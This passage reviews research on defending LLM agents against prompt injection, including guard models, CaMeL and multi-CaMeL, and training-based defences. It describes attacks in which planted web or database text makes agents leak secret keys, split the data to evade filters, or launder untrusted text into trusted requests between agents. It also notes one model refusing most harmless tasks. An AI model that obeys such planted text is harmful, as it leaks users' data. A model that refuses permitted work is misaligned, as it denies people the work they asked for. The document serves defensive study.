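Letting the target model make the final decision can reduce the harm from false alarms. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. A guard model reads the user's request, labels it harmful or harmless, and writes a short explanation. If the guard finds a problem, software adds the explanation to the request, and the target model reads both before answering. The guard checks the request rather than the output, but designers of output filters face the same choice between blocking and warning.

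The researchers trained a guard called GuardAdvisor from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They compared its judgements with those of four guards that normally act as a hard block, meaning that a flagged request gets a fixed refusal:

| Guard model | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 36% | 6% |
| WildGuard | 8% | 11% |
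| Granite Guardian | 8% | 11% |
| GuardAdvisor | 5% | 14% |

GuardAdvisor raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most harmful requests. Its test was slightly harder because its explanation also had to agree with its label. Under a hard block, every false alarm becomes an unnecessary refusal. Under the advisory method, the target model can read the warning and answer anyway, which can prevent these refusals but also allows it to answer harmful requests that the guard correctly flagged.

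Huang and colleagues conclude that advice maintains safety while substantially reducing unnecessary refusals, but they did not measure either effect against a hard block in a complete system. Their evidence on refusals is two examples, a creative request and a factual question about reproductive health. In both, the advice led to an acceptable answer, and they expected a hard block to refuse.

For safety, they offer a proof. If software forces the target model to refuse every flagged request, advice is exactly as safe as a hard block. But it then produces exactly the same refusals, so its advantage disappears. If the target model is free to answer, the proof gives only a limit:

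risk with advice ≤ risk with a block + β × P(flagged)

where β is the largest share of flagged requests to which the target model gives an unsafe answer. If the guard flags 2% of requests and β is 10%, advice adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. Huang and colleagues argue that a clear explanation should make β very small, but they did not measure it. Executors that ignore good advice from stronger models are a reason for caution.

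On harmless questions that tempt a model to overstate what it knows, a judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer with GuardAdvisor's advice 69% of the time and the original answer 28% of the time. GuardAdvisor added a delay of 2% to 3% when one request in 1,000 was harmful, and 8% to 10% when one in ten was.

The guard could be misled by what it reads, such as text in the request that imitates its verdict, but the paper does not test this. Advice seems best suited to borderline questions, where an unnecessary refusal is a real loss and a slightly unsafe answer does limited harm. A hard block is better when an agent is about to send a password to a stranger.

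### Leaks that never appear in the answer

These filters work only if they check the right output. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), a team at eBay, asked an agent to summarise web pages. Software automatically added each page's title, description and text to the agent's context, which also contained a secret key. A hidden instruction on the page told the agent to include the key in a web request to the attacker's server. The agent could send the key and then write an ordinary summary for the user.

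Data reached the attacker in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those cases, the final answer looked harmless. The paper describes this as output checks missing 95% of successful attacks, although the researchers do not appear to have run a filter. Their point is that a filter on the final answer would have found nothing. The agent ran on a small Qwen2.5 model with almost no system prompt, so the 88% figure is weak evidence about current products. The 95% figure is more general, because an agent can send a web request without mentioning it.

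They then tried several defences, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Markers around text from the web | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% |
| Markers and warning | 57% |
| List of permitted websites | 0% |

When the agent was limited to a list of permitted websites, it still tried to contact the attacker in every run, and software blocked every request. Three other checks on outgoing requests also stopped every leak, but those results are less informative. One check looked for suspicious words in web addresses, and the attacker's address apparently contained one. The other two inspected the data in each request, but the agent tried to send anything in only 23% of runs with one and in none with the other. The checks should not have affected the model's behaviour, because they ran after it had written the request.

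A list of permitted destinations would also have stopped the emails in *OMNI-LEAK*. It would not have stopped a variant in which the planted text told the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every email attack, but it carried out this version once in every 78 to 500 queries when the attacker didn't know the database's layout. A filter that checks only destinations would allow writes to the company's own database, and such writes also look less suspicious to a model than emails to a stranger.

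An attacker can also make each request look harmless. Lan and colleagues used a planted instruction to make the agent split the key into four pieces and send them separately. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper gives a lower share for the first three requests together than for the first one alone. The extra steps made the attack less reliable, and data was sent out in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on where the instruction was. A filter has to combine evidence from several requests to detect a key split in this way.

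Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, whose work Naik and colleagues cite, found that people can exploit the same weakness on a larger scale by dividing a harmful task among several models, each of which produces something harmless. To detect this, someone has to connect the pieces. AdvGuard, a detector by Nayan and colleagues, connects related questions within one session, and they suggest that the idea could extend to other attacks. But AdvGuard does not cover attackers who spread questions over several accounts, and no single company can inspect all the requests if the models belong to different companies.

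### Agents that exchange internal states

In some experimental systems, agents pass each other their key-value caches instead of text. An agent's cache stores the results of its calculations on everything it has processed so far. Passing the cache directly avoids converting those results into words and back, but leaves no text for a filter to check at the handover.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked such a system in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*. They ran four agents on the same problems with and without a hostile text instruction, and kept the cases in which the instruction turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They calculated a direction from the differences between the agents' internal states in the two runs, much as in the experiments on role confusion. They then shifted the internal states of a run without the instruction along that direction.

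Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 87.0% to as low as 2.7%, even though the clean run contained no hostile text. Changing the caches passed between agents usually did more damage than changing the hidden states inside one agent.

This attack requires access to the system's internal states, which an outsider who can only send text would not have. Wang and colleagues reported the strongest setting they found for each type of change, and they measured only wrong answers, not leaks or jailbreaks. A filter on the last agent's text could still catch a password, but it would have more trouble catching a wrong answer to a maths problem, because it looks much like a right one.

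## Keeping instructions apart from data between agents

Instruction isolation stops untrusted text from acting as an instruction, whereas an output filter acts only after a model has written something harmful. Weaker methods label the text or train the model to distrust it, so they still rely on the model to ignore any instructions in it. Stronger methods use ordinary software to limit what the text can change, even if it misleads the model.

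### Marking untrusted text

Role tags show where each message came from, but a model may infer the source from the text's style instead, which is why forged reasoning works. Developers can mark untrusted text more conspicuously. Spotlighting puts the text between special symbols or re-encodes it, and instructs the model not to obey anything marked this way. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

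*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that marks cannot guarantee security by themselves. If a marking method never turns two different texts into the same marked text, a model could in principle undo it. So for every model that obeys an unmarked injection, there is a possible model that obeys the marked version in the same way. Marking is secure if the model obeys no marked text, but marking alone cannot ensure that.

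Training can make models more likely to obey such marks. *LTBD* (2026) describes markers whose internal representations are learned during training, so an attacker can't reproduce them by typing the same symbols. In tests on three small models, the most successful of five kinds of forgery worked at most 0.48% of the time. However, the training had included the same five kinds, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the markers would resist new attacks.

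### Attacks adapted to each defence

Most tests of defences use a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. In their search method, a model proposed changes to an attack, software scored the results, and the best versions went into the next round. They also trained attacker models and ran a competition with more than 500 people.

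These are the automated results for several defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71% |
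| Three other detectors | Detect injections with a separate model | Above 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its actions | 76% |

The table shows how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be, but it does not rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks. Several used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with instructions planted in some of the data. Its standard attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching.

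The search against the detectors had an unusual advantage: it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But people in the competition, who had much less feedback, also found successful attacks in every case that Nasr and colleagues evaluated. The exact rates depend on the search. *SpanGuard* (2026) reports rates of 58.1% and 64.5% for two searches against spotlighting. These are lower, but still far too high for an agent that handles money or private files.

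### Training on conflicts between instructions

Nasr and colleagues argue that training against attacks works only if the attacks improve along with the model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI to teach GPT-5 Mini the instruction hierarchy. An attacker model without safety training wrote a message that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tested it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revised it. A short program then checked whether the response had followed the higher-ranked instruction, for example by keeping a PIN secret.

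The rule they trained starts with every possible response and works down the ranking. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that satisfies the next instruction, the new set is

*B*′ = *B* ∩ *C* if any response is in both sets, and *B*′ = *B* otherwise

An instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-priority one. Taken literally, this rule means the model would have to obey the hotel page in the Lisbon example and list that hotel first, since the traveller never asked for a different order. OpenAI's Model Spec closes this gap by giving tool messages no authority.

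After training, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. A more demanding test used 127 paid workers, who could revise their attacks and shared a bounty for successes:

| Model | Assignments in which the worker succeeded | Average attempts per assignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 |

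The workers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded much less often. But their assignments came from the same 19 types of task used in training, so the gain may be smaller on other types. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes prompt injections, robustness rose only from 88% to 91%. The trained model also did slightly worse on two measures of ordinary chat quality.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed.

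### When a larger training set gives a weaker defence

Collecting more successful injections does not necessarily produce a more resistant agent. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared training sets from two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, PISmith collected 1,783 and RL-Hammer 1,671. The researchers then trained each model on the injections collected against it, using two training methods, and tested the results with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. These are the numbers of tasks hijacked by whichever attack did best:

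| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's set | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger set gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but only one difference was large. The others were one or two tasks and could be chance. The sets also came from different attackers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. It also does not show that training made agents easier to hijack than they were before training. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the 40 tasks were especially hard to defend because the researchers had picked ones on which simple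 attacks already worked against an untrained Qwen3-4B.

The most likely explanation is repetition. An attacker model that finds one trick, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, can keep earning its reward by rewording it. Both attackers were encouraged somewhat to vary their output, but variety was measured by differences in wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text could be enough. The target then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks.

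The researchers' own attacker gets an extra reward of

*s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* measures from 0 to 1 how well known techniques explain it. A reworded trick has an *E* near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. Agents trained with the complete method fell to at most 10% of adaptive attacks on the same 40 tasks, across three models.

Training can also make an agent less useful. An agent that abandons every task containing suspicious text is safe from injections but cannot do its job. In the comparison of training sets, Llama 3.1 8B's success on clean tasks fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. Li and Zhao (2026) likewise found in *The Autonomy Tax* that defensive training damaged agents' competence and still did not stop sophisticated attacks. With the complete *PIPETTE* method, however, Qwen3-4B finished slightly more clean tasks after training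 than before.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, assumes that untrusted text may deceive any model that reads it. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that plans never reads untrusted text and the model that reads it cannot act. A task runs as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out every step, including what to do in different circumstances.
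2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return as named values, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others keeps a record of them.
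5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the developer's security policy, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to send an itinerary to the address in a travel agent's letter. The planning model could write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
letter = read_file("agent's letter")
address = ask_reader("What is the agent's email address?", letter)
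itinerary = read_file("itinerary")
send_email(to=address, attachment=itinerary)
```

The address carries a label showing that it came from the letter. Suppose the policy is to ask the traveller before sending a private file to an address that the traveller did not supply. Three versions of the letter would then have these results:

| Content of the letter | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's real address | The software asks the traveller to confirm it |
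| The real address, plus an instruction to send a passport scan | The same question, and no scan goes out, because the program has no step for it |
| An attacker's address | The software asks the traveller to confirm it |

A fixed plan stops the passport scan but not the false address, which fits into a step that the traveller requested. Only the policy catches the false address, and it treats a real one the same way because both came from the letter, so the traveller has to notice the difference. A developer could reduce the number of approval questions by allowing addresses from the traveller's contact list, but frequent questions may still lead people to approve without reading.

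The separation also makes role confusion less dangerous. The reading model might mistake forged reasoning in the letter for its own earlier decision to send the scan, but it has no way to send anything. The planning model never reads the letter, so it never receives any request in the letter to reveal its system prompt.

### Choosing the wrong branch

Untrusted data can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its planning model had to anticipate what might appear, such as a cookie notice, and write a branch for it. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The reading model would give the program the advertisement's position, and the program would click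 on it and open the attacker's website while still following the plan.

A policy helps less with clicks on a screen. Software can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given position might close a notice, delete a file or open a hostile site. Foerster and colleagues compared the screen with the page's underlying code and used a second model as another check, then developed attacks on both checks.

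Planning in advance was also difficult. The average program contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

### Why protecting each agent does not protect the system

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

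The attack worked in four steps:

1. The database agent followed its plan and returned the records, including the planted instruction. Its planning model never saw them.
2. The orchestrator also followed its plan. Its reading model summarised the records, and its planning model saw neither the records nor the summary.
3. The orchestrator's program put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
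4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

Every agent did what CaMeL requires. The failure occurred between them, when text labelled as untrusted data became part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same change of authority occurred when the Lisbon planner pasted the hotel notes into the writer's task, and when a comment from adk-bot started a privileged agent in Google's repository. A policy in the notification agent might not have helped, because the outside address now appeared to come from the user.

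They also prove that this weakness is hard to avoid. It can arise in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, if users can ask an agent to pass on what it finds. If the agent with the tool has a subagent, a user can ask that agent to read the text and then use the result to instruct the subagent. If the agent has only an orchestrator above it, the orchestrator can call the agent once to fetch the text and again with a task based on that text. In both cases, untrusted text becomes an instruction. The proof shows only that some requests create this opening.

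Running CaMeL in each agent still stops attacks that need an agent to change its own plan. In *OMNI-LEAK*, planted text made the database agent fetch private records that the employee's question did not require. With CaMeL, the same attack failed in all five trials. The design is a better reason for confidence than so few trials, because the planning model never reads the planted text, so the text cannot add a database query.

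### Two channels between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which splits each delegated task into a message in ordinary language, which the subagent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which only the subagent's program can use. In the applicants example, the notification agent would receive a message with the instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and the summary would be passed separately as a value.

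The interpreter enforces this with two rules. It rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so an orchestrator cannot paste the summary into the instruction even if its planning model writes a program that tries to. It also keeps each value's labels when the value moves to another agent. This record of origin, or provenance, would let the notification agent apply a policy to an address that came from the database two agents earlier. The summaries in *Compaction Laundering* lose this record.

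In the Lisbon example, the planner would instruct the writer to produce a report from the supplied notes. The writer's reading model would receive the hotel owner's sentence and might repeat it in the report, but the sentence could not give the writer a new task.

To test the design, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, dividing the tools for each setting among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack for every model and design:

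| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. This small difference probably understates the benefit of multi-CaMeL, because the benchmark uses standard attacks that were not designed to cross from one agent to another. The attack on the applicants' details did cross between agents, and it worked on a newer model than the two that failed here.

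Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for these attacks could be as high as 0.4%. GPT-5.5's result without CaMeL shows only that it resisted this set of attacks. MetaSecAlign also looked secure against AgentDojo's standard attacks until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. The case for multi-CaMeL depends more on its rules than on its score.

### The loss in task success

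The same experiments measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when there was no attack. A second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. The researchers left out 29 of its tasks because the necessary data did not exist. Each cell gives the success rate with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL:

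| Model | AssetOpsBench | MultiAgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1%, 79.5% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0%, 67.9% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3%, 48.2% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4%, 50.9% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3%, 20.5%, 26.8% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |

Moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models, which is fair for that step, but the total loss is much larger. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter of its successes, even though it had already resisted the attacks that the defense protects against. Claude Fable 5's scores there are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they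 resembled a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take another step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, a subagent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, which the orchestrator's program used without checking.

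Advice would be hard to use under the same rules. If an advisor has read a hotel page, its advice depends on a tool's output, so multi-CaMeL would treat the advice as data. The executor's program could quote the advice or use it to choose between planned branches, but the executor's planning model could not read it and make a better plan.

### What the guarantee covers

Multi-CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to any agent's plan. This depends on several assumptions:

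- The user's request and the descriptions of the tools are trustworthy.
- Every subagent has one orchestrator, and agents communicate only through delegated tasks and their results. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need further rules.
- The interpreter correctly tracks what each value depends on.

The current software does not fully meet the last condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a flaw that other researchers found in the original CaMeL interpreter, which theirs extends. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the page determined it. That value could then enter a message that should contain only trusted text.

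The guarantee also does not cover false information. If the hotel page gives the wrong price, the report may repeat it. Security policies can limit where such data goes, but the experiments used none, so they did not test whether policies would stop a false address or how much the policies would interfere with ordinary work.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that the original design does not inspect the final answer either. A summary could repeat a planted instruction, and the reader might follow it. Secrets can also leak through the agent's behaviour. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a program contacts a website, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

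CaMeL's guarantee does not cover harmful requests from the user, because the system treats the user as the source of legitimate instructions. If someone jailbreaks the planning model into writing a harmful program, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids one of the steps. Safety training and output filters are therefore still necessary.

### Signed messages and limited permissions

Developers can add some protection between agents without fixing every plan in advance. Paul and Nandy tested four such defences on the six-agent system for analysing financial documents in which they had measured attacks. Agents signed their messages cryptographically and attached a record of who had contributed to them. Software checked text entering or leaving each agent for instructions and unexpected formats, limited each agent to the tools its role required, and looked for unusual patterns of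 communication. These are the attack success rates by route:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the system prompt | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
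| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper reports an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each route by its number of attack types gives 31.2% for the first row but 3.2% for the last, so one of the published figures seems to be wrong. Oddly, the checks on text had no effect on messages between agents, although they covered those messages.

Signing messages reduced attacks sent through them by 91%, which Paul and Nandy attribute to attackers being unable to forge signatures. Signing works against a message inserted from outside, but not against an honest agent that passes on a planted instruction. The record attached to a message could show the recipient that a web page had contributed to it, but the paper does not explain how the recipient would use this information. Multi-CaMeL tracks each value instead of each message, and its interpreter acts on the values' labels.

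The 4.2% comes from one system running models from 2024, with 50 prepared versions of each attack. The researchers had revised those attacks to get past the system prompt's warnings, but had not adapted them to the new defences. An attacker who adapted to the signatures, checks and monitoring would probably do better.

The limits on tools are harder to get around because software enforces them regardless of what a model reads. An attacker who hijacks the agent that searches documents cannot use it to run code. But the hijacked agent can still ask another agent that has permission to run the code.
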